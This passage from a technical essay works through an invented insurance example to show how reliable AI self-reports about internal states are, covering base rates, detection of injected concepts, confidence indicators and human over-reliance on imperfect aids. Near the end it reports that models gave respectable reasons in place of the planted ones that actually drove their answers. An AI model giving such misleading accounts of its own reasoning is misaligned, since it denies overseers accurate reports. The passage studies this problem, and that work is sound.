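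The robot researchers' limit has the same form. For the insurance model, F* is 3.8% at a 5% threshold, 1.8% at a 10% threshold and 0.2% at a 50% threshold. The 50% threshold might apply to blocking a payment, if wrongly blocking one is as bad as letting a bad one through. By the rule of three, it takes about 80, 165 and 1,500 trials with no false alarms to show that the false alarm rate is below these limits. The operator's 100 trials are therefore enough to justify a $50 check against a $1,000 loss, but far too few to justify blocking payments.

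Running more trials can't make a useless report useful. Ferrara points out that with thousands of trials, an interval can be narrow enough to exclude zero even when the effect is far too small to matter. A model with a 3.2% hit rate and a 3.0% false alarm rate would pass a significance test if the experiment were large enough, but a "yes" from it would only raise a probability of 1% to 1.07%.

There is a good objection to using the upper bound at all. Vickers, van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis* that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected value on current evidence, and treat statistical uncertainty as a reason to gather more data. They describe a hypothetical model for deciding who needs a prostate biopsy, which would spare 9 in every 100 patients the procedure. In a study of 600 patients, its advantage narrowly misses statistical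 significance (p = 0.058). Rejecting the model for that reason would lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

On this view, the insurance operator should use a best estimate of the false alarm rate, but zero false alarms in 100 trials doesn't give a firm one. The correction used for d′ adds half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 0.5%, so a "yes" would mean a 29% chance of a disturbance. Another common correction adds a whole false alarm, which gives a rate of about 1% and lowers that chance to 17%. Both chances are above a 10% threshold, while the pessimistic estimate of 6.3% is below it. For a $50 check, it seems reasonable to use the best estimate and start checking, since the operator will soon find out how many of the alarms were real. For blocking payments, even the best estimates fall short of the 50% threshold.

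Live claims can also help settle this. The probability that a "yes" is true equals

base rate × hit rate / share of all claims that get a "yes"

and anyone can count the "yes" replies without knowing which ones are true. If 317 of 10,000 live claims get a "yes", the pessimistic figure was about right. If only 70 do, then a "yes" means about a 29% chance of a disturbance, assuming that the base rate really is 1% and the hit rate really is 20%.

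### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the model's hit and false alarm rates are the same in live use as in the test. A change in the question's wording alone can make this assumption false. Lindsey's plainer question about anything unusual got a "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. At a base rate of 1%, the report could then change a decision only if the threshold lay between 0.73% and 2.1%, so a $1,000 loss would no longer justify acting on it.

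It also assumes that one hit rate fits every kind of disturbance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma's hit rate averaged 38.2% but ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the concept. With 3% false alarms and a base rate of 1%, the average hit rate implies that a "yes" is true 11% of the time. If live claims involve only disturbances that the model detects 90% of the time, the figure is 23%. If they involve only disturbances that it never detects, every "yes" is a false alarm. The average is right only when live claims contain the same mix of disturbances as the test.

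The threshold calculation assigns the same loss to every missed disturbance. *The threshold model revisited* separates the ordinary case, in which losses and probabilities are independent, from cases in which they are linked. They could easily be linked here. If the model reports small errors more readily than frauds, a "yes" mostly identifies minor problems, and the operator should calculate a separate range for each kind of loss.

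Finally, asking the model twice may strengthen a weak report only slightly. If two "yes" replies were independent, each would multiply the odds by 6.7, and together they would raise a 1% probability to 31%. But a model that raised a false alarm because of an odd phrase in a claim will probably do so again when it rereads the phrase, in which case the second "yes" adds almost nothing. The operator can measure how much it adds by asking twice in the tests and counting two "yes" replies as a separate kind of report, with its own hit and false alarm rates.

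### Estimating how common a state is

The base rate is usually the figure that the operator knows least about. The reports themselves can help to estimate it, even when they are too weak to act on one at a time. The share of claims that get a "yes" is made up of true and false alarms:

share of "yes" = hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (share of "yes" − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

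Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Suppose further tests produce 90 false alarms in 3,000 control trials, a rate of 3%, and 100 hits in 500, a rate of 20%. One month, 470 of 10,000 live claims get a "yes". The estimated base rate is (4.7% − 3%)/(20% − 3%), or 10%. At that base rate a single "yes" is true only 43% of the time, so the operator still shouldn't block a payment because of one. But the operator has learned that something is disturbing roughly a tenth of the claims, which is a good reason to investigate.

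Even with 3,500 test trials, the estimate's 95% interval runs from about 5.5% to 14.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the hit rate and false alarm rate are close together. Here they differ by 17 percentage points, so the correction divides by 0.17, which makes any error in the numerator about six times larger.

With only the original 100 control trials, the correction would be close to useless. If 317 of 10,000 claims got a "yes", the base rate could be 1% if the false alarm rate is 3%, or 16% if it is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a real survey. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly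 because the false positive rate came from a validation study with only 32 women who did not have HIV.

Edwards and colleagues also explain what an impossible answer means. If 2% of live claims got a "yes" and the operator had measured a false alarm rate of 3%, the formula would give a negative base rate. If chance doesn't explain the difference, the test rates don't apply to live claims, and the operator shouldn't use them for single reports either.

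If a model never replies "yes", we can still put an upper limit on the base rate, provided the model's hit rate is known and above zero. For example, if a model with a proven hit rate of 20% replies "yes" to none of 100 live claims, its long-run share of "yes" replies is probably below 3%, so the base rate is probably below 15%. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI system that takes food orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. They conclude that when a gate reports nothing, no correction can recover the true rate. This is right for their gate, which may have had a hit rate of zero, but too strong as a general rule.

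The correction still works when the base rate changes, because it needs only the hit and false alarm rates to stay the same. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared it with several other methods in a simulation where the state's frequency differed between the test data and the live data. The corrected estimate stayed close to the true value, while the others drifted because they carried over a quantity from the test data that depends on the base rate.

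They also asked when it would be better to have people label a random sample of cases directly. When they compared chatbot answers, direct labeling gave a more precise estimate than using any of the seven AI judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, one of the smaller judges beat direct labeling. The insurance model is far too weak to do so. If the operator had people audit 3,500 random live claims instead of running 3,500 test trials, the audit would estimate a 10% base rate to within about 1 percentage point, compared with 4.5 from the model's reports.

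An audit measures the base rate only for the month when the operator does it, though. The test trials remain useful as long as the model, the prompt and the kinds of claims stay the same. The trials are also better at measuring changes than levels, because an error in the false alarm rate affects every month about equally. If the share of "yes" replies rises from 3.17% to 4.7% from one month to the next, the base rate has risen by about 9 percentage points, give or take 4. The operator could run one audit to find the starting level, then watch the pooled reports for a change large enough to justify another audit.

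## Testing whether a confidence indicator picks out the good reports

On the pessimistic figures, the insurance operator's model answers yes for 317 of 10,000 claims and is correct on 20 of them. That calculation treats all 317 replies alike. If a score attached to each reply showed which were more likely to be true, the operator could act on those and treat only the rest as absent.

Suppose the model gives a confidence figure with each "yes", and a cut-off keeps 10 of the 20 true alarms and 30 of the 297 false ones (these numbers are invented). Above the cut-off, 10 of 40 replies are true, or 25%. Below it, 10 of 277 are true, or 3.6%. If a $50 check prevents a loss of $500, the action threshold is 10%. Following up every "yes" would lose money, but following up only the 40 confident ones would cost $2,000 and save $5,000.

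A confidence indicator is any score meant to show how much to trust a single answer or report. The model may generate the score, or someone may compute it from token probabilities, activations or repeated answers. Most research tests these indicators on factual answers, because researchers can look up whether they are right.

### Calibration and discrimination

An indicator is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are right, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The operator needs discrimination to choose among answers, and good calibration doesn't guarantee it.

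*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary models. One reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to trust. The other is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence of 88% is too high, but a user who keeps only the answers marked 95% gets no errors.

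The less useful model scores better on the most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error. This measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The error is zero for the first model and 16 percentage points for the second.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If answers marked 95% turn out to be right 80% of the time, the operator can read "95%" as 80%. This relabeling can't fix an indicator that doesn't discriminate, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

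### Measures of discrimination

An ROC curve can also show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, if right answers above the cut-off count as hits and wrong ones as false alarms. Psychologists call this a type 2 curve because it concerns a judgment about one's own answer, whereas a type 1 judgment concerns the question. The area under the curve is again the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

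The area depends partly on how well the model does the task, because the evidence behind an answer also limits how informative its confidence can be. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives a measure of efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means they lose some of it.

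In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three models tasks with two possible answers and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The models had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others. The table gives the type 2 area, with the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ in brackets.

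| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.87 (0.86) | 0.80 (0.69) | 0.85 (0.90) |
| Speech or writing | 0.73 (0.87) | 0.63 (0.65) | 0.67 (0.77) |
| Missing "the" | 0.77 (0.83) | 0.57 (0.71) | 0.55 (0.69) |

The two measures can disagree. Mistral on speech or writing has a higher ratio than DeepSeek on positive or negative, but a much lower area. Servajean and Servajean treat this as a weakness of the area, which it is for comparing how well models monitor themselves. But a deployer needs to know how useful the scores are now, which the area measures. The ratio is a rough guide to how much the scores could improve without a better model. Mistral's confidence about missing words, for example, uses a good part of the available information, but there is so little of it that a right answer outranks a wrong one only 55% of the time.

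Meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two possible answers. For open questions, such as who wrote a certain book, an evaluator can only sort answers into right and wrong. Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, which pushes their ratio toward 1 however well the model monitors itself. He had used the ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper and replaced it with a measure from information theory:

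share of uncertainty removed = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at its confidence, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully separates right answers from wrong ones.

### What the corrected results show

Cacioli applied these measures to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 224,000 trials. The indicator was the average log-probability of the words in the answer, so the models did not have to state their confidence. On trivia questions at the standard setting, the type 2 areas ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, and confidence removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty.

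These differences affect how much accuracy a user gains by discarding a model's less confident answers. Google's Gemma 2 was the most accurate model on the full set of trivia questions, at 62.7%, ahead of the chat version of Llama 3 at 58.4%. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, Llama rose to 82.8% and Gemma to 80.1%. Ranking the four models by these gains gave the same order as ranking them by the information measure. Four models are a small sample, but the reversal shows why a deployer who plans to discard doubtful answers shouldn't choose a model by its overall accuracy.

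Llama's figures also illustrate the information measure. If the more confident half of its answers is right 82.8% of the time, the other half is right 34.0% of the time. Knowing which half an answer falls into removes about 19% of the uncertainty about whether it is right. Cacioli used eight levels of confidence instead of two and got 26%.

Confidence was least informative on science and technology in all four models. For Gemma, it removed 8% of the uncertainty on that subject, compared with 28% on popular culture. A cut-off that works well on average could therefore fail on one subject.

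Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. But the automatic grader had often marked right answers wrong when they came inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers. After Cacioli corrected the grading, one model's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and the pattern disappeared on one of the two sets of questions. Meyer and colleagues had a similar but smaller problem, with seven right answers initially marked wrong. Because a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, an evaluator should check confident "errors" by hand before concluding that the model is overconfident.

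### Choosing an indicator

| Indicator | What the operator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Only the model's text | Clusters on a few numbers |
| Token probability | A provider that reveals it | Also reflects how fluent the wording is |
| Probe (a classifier that reads activations) | Activations and labeled cases | May not transfer to new kinds of questions |
| Agreement across samples | Several answers per case | Repeated errors look like confidence |

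Stated percentages are less fine-grained than they look. Dai and Wang's *Beyond 0–100* (2026) found that three values accounted for between 78% and 92% of the confidence ratings from each of six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68.4% of cases, and 79% of those answers were right. Even the strictest cut-off would therefore keep about two-thirds of its answers, with about one in five of them wrong, and an operator who wanted only the best tenth could not use the ratings to find it.

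All the models had a higher ratio of meta-d′ to d′ when Dai and Wang asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 20. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Some of their questions were open mathematics problems, where Cacioli's objection to the ratio applies, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, trying both scales is easy. Trying several wordings is also worthwhile, since most benchmarks use only one, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026).

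Token probabilities do better than stated percentages in small models. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. A score based on the first token of the answer had an average area of 0.820, compared with 0.700 for stated confidence. Agreement in meaning across several samples reached 0.793 but took more computation.

Newer and larger models may state their confidence better. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had areas of about 0.95 for two such models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. But the two models made only nine and eight mistakes, so the areas are imprecise, and trivia questions may be an easy case. On difficult science and mathematics questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that stated confidence, token probability and agreement were each too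 unreliable to be used alone to decide when GPT-4.1 mini should abstain. On the mathematics problems, the model gave a readable confidence figure in only 3 of 50 cases.

Probes can find information that a model's stated confidence lacks. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes recovered a well-calibrated signal from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities were overconfident. *LLM Microscope* (2025) used activations at the first word to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether answers would be right. However, few deployers can read activations, and *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a probe trained once generalizes poorly.

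Some of this success comes from recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Once the baseline accounted for question difficulty, the activations added little to predictions across questions, though they could still distinguish between two answers to the same question.

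Knowing how difficult each claim is helps the operator decide which ones to send to a person, but it doesn't help in choosing among several decisions on one claim. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) therefore computed areas within each problem instead of pooling all the problems. One common score, based on how strongly a model favors particular words, did worse than chance in several tests, with an area as low as 0.318. The operator should test an indicator on the kind of choice it will be used to make.

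### Asking the same question several times

If five tries were independent, counting any "yes" as an alarm would raise the hit rate for disturbed claims from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). False alarms would also rise, from 3% to 14%, so each alarm would be weaker evidence than a single "yes" is now. Requiring at least two "yes" replies out of five would work better, with 26% hits and 0.8% false alarms.

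These figures assume independence, which fails if the model notices some disturbances much more easily than others. In the extreme case, a model that always notices one-fifth of disturbances and never notices the rest has a hit rate of 20% no matter how often the operator asks.

Gemma 3 27B comes fairly close to this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divides 500 injected concepts into 242 that the model detected 66.1% of the time on average and 258 that it detected 8.8% of the time. If the model detected every concept at the overall average rate of about 37%, it would detect 90% of them at least once in five tries. With the two groups' actual averages, it would detect at most about 67%, because it would still miss most of the harder concepts. The 63 concepts that Gemma never detected would probably stay undetected after 50 tries.

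Agreement between samples about content has the same problem. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the Qwen model's most common wrong guess was "apple", so several samples could easily agree on it. The Qwen model that Kulveit and colleagues tested named "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but also 43% of the time when a different concept was injected. If nine concepts were injected equally often, only about a quarter of its "programming" answers would be right, and asking again would mostly produce the same word.

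Factual errors also repeat across samples. Meyer and colleagues found that all three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement is informative only to the extent that a model's errors vary between samples, which the operator can measure on claims where the truth is known.

### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

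A model may have no special advantage in predicting whether its own answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers would be right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, apparently because Qwen could answer more of the questions. When the researchers hid the answers to remove this advantage, they still found little sign that either model had special information about itself.

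In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests can hide real self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations on the same question. Across all questions, probes using the other model's activations mostly did as well as those using the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that detects what one model knows will usually also predict whether the other is right.

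When the probes were tested only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A plausible explanation is that models differ in which facts they remember, while a hard calculation is hard for all of them.

So models seem to have some private information about their factual knowledge, but it is a small part of what makes confidence useful. For the insurance operator, a second, stronger model may judge a decision better than the model that made it. The operator can test this by having both models score the same audited claims and comparing the areas.

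### Confidence in a report about an internal state

The evidence above mostly concerns confidence in answers, but the operator's question about disturbances calls for confidence in a report about an internal state. An audit can settle whether a decision was right far more easily than whether something unusual affected it.

Success with the first question is weak evidence about the second. Naphade and colleagues argue that asking a model to judge its own answers often tests its knowledge of the world rather than of its own state. *Don't Ask* cites evidence that a model forms the basis for its stated confidence while it writes the answer and holds it until asked. The model may not form a similar basis for confidence about a disturbance it never noticed.

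Direct tests are rare. Among the eight open models that Ferrara tested, confidence predicted correctness better than chance in only two. One had an area of 0.587, which may be luck, since it was one of the best two of eight. The other, the Qwen model that always denied any change, had an area of 0.647. Its average confidence in the denial was 86% when nothing had changed and 62% when something had.

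That difference is real but small for practical purposes. If the scores follow two equally wide bell curves, an area of 0.647 means that a cut-off with 3% false alarms would catch only about 9% of the alterations. The invented insurance model catches 20% at the same false alarm rate just by answering "yes".

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) report a larger, related test in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Here the other model had learned a secret word that it never wrote, and the oracle had to name it. The oracle's answer is a verbal report about an internal state with a known right answer, though it isn't quite a self-report. They tested four oracles on 6,000 samples for each method.

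| Source of the confidence score | Type 2 area across the four oracles |
|---|---|
| Number written by the oracle | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Agreement across 20 samples | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Probability of each of 20 candidate words | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The confidence numbers the oracles wrote were useless for picking out good reports. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question but reading the probabilities of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", gave a useful signal. Agreement between repeated answers also worked, although it fails when a model keeps repeating one wrong word.

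Scoring a list of candidates worked best. The more confident half of those answers was right at least 90% of the time with every oracle, compared with 53% to 65% for all the answers. An operator whose provider reveals token probabilities could try this by listing the common disturbances, such as a planted instruction or an irrelevant postcode, along with "none of these", and scoring each option. The list would have to be fairly complete, because in the experiment the right word was always on it. The experiment didn't test whether a model can do this for its own states, so the operator would need to test it on claims with known disturbances.

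### Adopting a cut-off

A good area under the curve shows that some cut-off may be useful, but the operator still has to choose one and test it on new claims. The test should measure how accurate the reports above the cut-off are, what share of cases the cut-off keeps, and whether both figures hold for each kind of claim.

For a rare state, the operator has to calculate the accuracy of a confident "yes" from the live base rate and the hit and false alarm rates at the cut-off, just as for a plain "yes". The 25% in the example at the start of this section assumes that only 0.3% of undisturbed claims get a confident "yes". To show that the rate is that low, the operator needs about 1,000 undisturbed claims with no confident "yes" among them.

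For confidence in answers, the operator can read the accuracy directly from the test if the test questions resemble the live ones. If 45 of 50 answers above the cut-off are right, the true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

A stricter cut-off can make the remaining replies more accurate, but it keeps fewer of them. The cut-off in the example keeps 40 of the 317 "yes" replies and loses half of the true alarms. Raising it further might make the remaining replies accurate enough to justify blocking a payment, but if that leaves two replies a year, the operator has gained little. By plotting accuracy against the share of replies kept for every possible cut-off, the operator can find the loosest one that still meets the action threshold.

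Checking each kind of claim separately guards against the weakness that Cacioli found in science and technology. Suppose 180 of the 200 decisions above a confidence cut-off are right, including 150 of 155 on car insurance and 30 of 45 on travel insurance. If the operator needs 85% accuracy, the cut-off passes overall, at 90%, and for car claims, at 97%, but fails for travel claims, at 67%. The operator can use it for car claims, but should treat the model's confidence about travel claims as absent until a stricter cut-off passes on new cases.

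## Allowing for how people use unreliable reports

On the pessimistic figures, the insurance operator gains $4,150 per 10,000 claims by checking the 317 that get a "yes", if each check costs $50 and a successful one prevents a loss of $1,000. That assumes staff check all 317 and treat the other 9,683 claims exactly as they would have without the model. In practice, staff may skip checks after a run of false alarms, and they may take a "no" as a reason to stop looking for themselves.

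Suppose claims adjusters already notice and correct a tenth of the disturbed decisions in their ordinary reading, at no extra cost. The alarm then adds 18 catches instead of 20, and the gain falls to $2,150. The adjusters would also have noticed 8 of the 80 disturbed decisions on which the model answers "no". If seeing the "no" makes them read less carefully and they notice only 5, the operator loses $3,000, which turns the $2,150 gain into an $850 loss.

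### Appropriate reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, define appropriate reliance as relying on the AI when it is right and on yourself when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure this by having people answer a question, showing them the AI's advice and letting them answer again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that they don't switch to.

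This definition needs a change for reports about rare states. An adjuster who checks a claim after a "yes" and finds nothing has followed a false alarm, but was still right to check, because a 6.3% chance of a disturbance is above the 5% action threshold. An adjuster who drops a planned check after a "no" will usually miss nothing, but the "no" is rarely strong enough evidence to justify dropping it. People rely on self-reports appropriately when they act on those that move the probability across their action threshold and ignore the rest.

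### Alarms and diagnostic aids

Psychologists have studied imperfect alarms for decades, mostly in aviation and similar work. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 studies of people using imperfect diagnostic aids. They plotted 35 data points from these studies, comparing each aid's reliability (how often it was right) with how much it helped or hurt performance. On the fitted line, people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%.

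Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the threshold nearer 75%. They also note that people may keep depending on an aid that is less reliable than that, even when they would do better to ignore it. So an operator can't assume that staff will stop using an unreliable report on their own.

False alarms make people less likely to respond when an alarm sounds, and misses make them less likely to trust its silence. Researchers call responding to the alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than above. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) found both effects with aids that were 60% reliable. When the aid was prone to false alarms, people were slower to turn to the system it was warning them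 about. When it was prone to misses, they looked less at their surveillance task.

Some false alarms can be worth having. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a steering task and an alert for approaching aircraft that was right 75% of the time. One version made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 events, and the other made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Pilots complied less readily with the second version's alerts, but they were more accurate and steered better. However, more than half of the events were real conflicts, so 42 of the second version's 58 alarms were true, whereas only 20 of 317 would be true in the insurance office.

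The adjusters also can't learn from the model's misses. Pilots could see a missed aircraft on the display, but nobody sees a missed disturbance unless someone checks the claim. Adjusters do make a fruitless check after every false alarm, so they will learn to distrust the "yes", which is the more useful reply, and will have little reason to distrust the "no".

### Why 70% is not a cut-off for self-reports

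Wickens and Dixon's 70% reliability figure compares an aided person with the same person working alone. The people in these studies could generally see the raw data as well as the aid's answer, and a poor aid did harm by drawing them away from a judgment they could have made better themselves. We therefore can't simply adopt the figure as a rule and treat any self-report below 70% reliability as absent.

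An adjuster can read the claim, but can't see whether something unusual affected the model's processing. A weak report may therefore be more useful than a similarly weak cockpit alarm, because the adjuster has less other evidence about the problem. It may also be more dangerous, because the adjuster can't independently check the model's internal state to catch the report's errors. The synthesis doesn't show which effect is larger.

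Reliability is also a poor measure when the state is rare. The insurance model answers correctly on 9,623 of 10,000 claims, or 96%, which is far above either threshold, yet only 6.3% of its "yes" replies are true. A model that always answered "no" would be right 99% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe equate 75% reliability with a d′ of 1.35. The insurance model falls below that, because its 20% hit rate and 3% false alarm rate give a d′ of 1.04.

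### Poor use of good aids

People also get less from accurate aids than they could. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), Bartlett and McCarley asked people to detect signals alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid didn't. People tended to give the aids too little weight. This hardly mattered with the 60% aid, which deserved little weight anyway, but with the better aids people performed well below what was possible.

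In an earlier experiment, people made inefficient use of an aid that was 93% reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had people judge with the aid's help whether an image contained more blue or more orange, and compared the results with seven models of how a person might combine their own judgment with the aid's. Performance came closest to the two least efficient models, whether the aid gave only an answer or also showed the strength of its evidence. In one inefficient strategy, the person settles every disagreement with a coin flip. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone would then be right about 81.5% of the time, but would be right 93% of the time by copying the aid.

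Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent people from misusing AI output. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some conditions, because the radiologists imperfectly combined the predictions with their own knowledge.

When people can't see the raw data, they often follow an aid about as often as it is right, which psychologists call probability matching. If adjusters did this with the "yes" replies, they would check about 20 of the 317 claims and find one or two disturbances. The operator's gain would shrink from $4,150 to about $260. If adjusters have no other way to tell which alarms are true, a fixed rule to check every "yes" avoids this loss.

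### How people read a model's confidence

People mostly have to judge a language model's reliability from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. Across the main experiments, 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they took from its token probabilities and didn't show to participants.

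The models' hidden confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

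The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". When they kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's hidden confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, so people can use honest expressions of doubt. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because they didn't know enough to choose better ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old now. However, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks.

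People can also rely on displayed uncertainty scores instead of checking answers themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, each step of the argument or each word.

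| Scores shown | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| For each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |

The step-by-step scores cut link clicks by 43% and web searches by 28%, and word-by-word scores raised agreement with the model to 73.0%. Neither improved accuracy. In the insurance example, the $2,150 gain would disappear if adjusters noticed 27% less after a "no". Clicks aren't the same as errors caught, but a fall of that size is clearly possible.

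Studies of showing users an AI's confidence have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low confidence scores made users slower and less trusting, and their performance fell slightly.

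Practice can help people use unreliable reports. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to predict whether an AI was right about which color of moving dots was more common. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence scores meant. They were in much the same position as someone reading a self-report. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

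But after every trial, these participants learned whether the AI was right, and its scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. An adjuster gets slower and noisier feedback. If one alarm in 16 is true, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the first 30 will all be false, and the adjuster may then reasonably conclude that the alarm is useless. A model's confidence can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people's confidence moved toward the AI's and stayed there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on their decisions weakened the effect.

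### How people read a model's explanations

Adding the model's reasons to a report tends to make people trust it more, whether or not the reasons are true. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. A self-report about an internal state has no outside source to cite, so it lacks one of the features that helped.

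Explanations can also lead people to neglect what they already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment with 752 people who had relevant information that the AI lacked. Showing them the AI's reasoning, whether brief or long, made them agree with the AI more and use their own information less. An adjuster who knows that a customer's address recently changed might ignore that fact after reading a confident account of the model's reasons.

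Omissions are the most worrying errors in a model's explanations, and people notice them least often. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral situation, sometimes with an error inserted. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those missing an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone, but hardly changed how much people said they trusted the model.

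Misleading self-reports often leave something out. For example, models gave Hao and colleagues respectable reasons instead of the planted ones. Nothing in such an explanation would look wrong to a reader.

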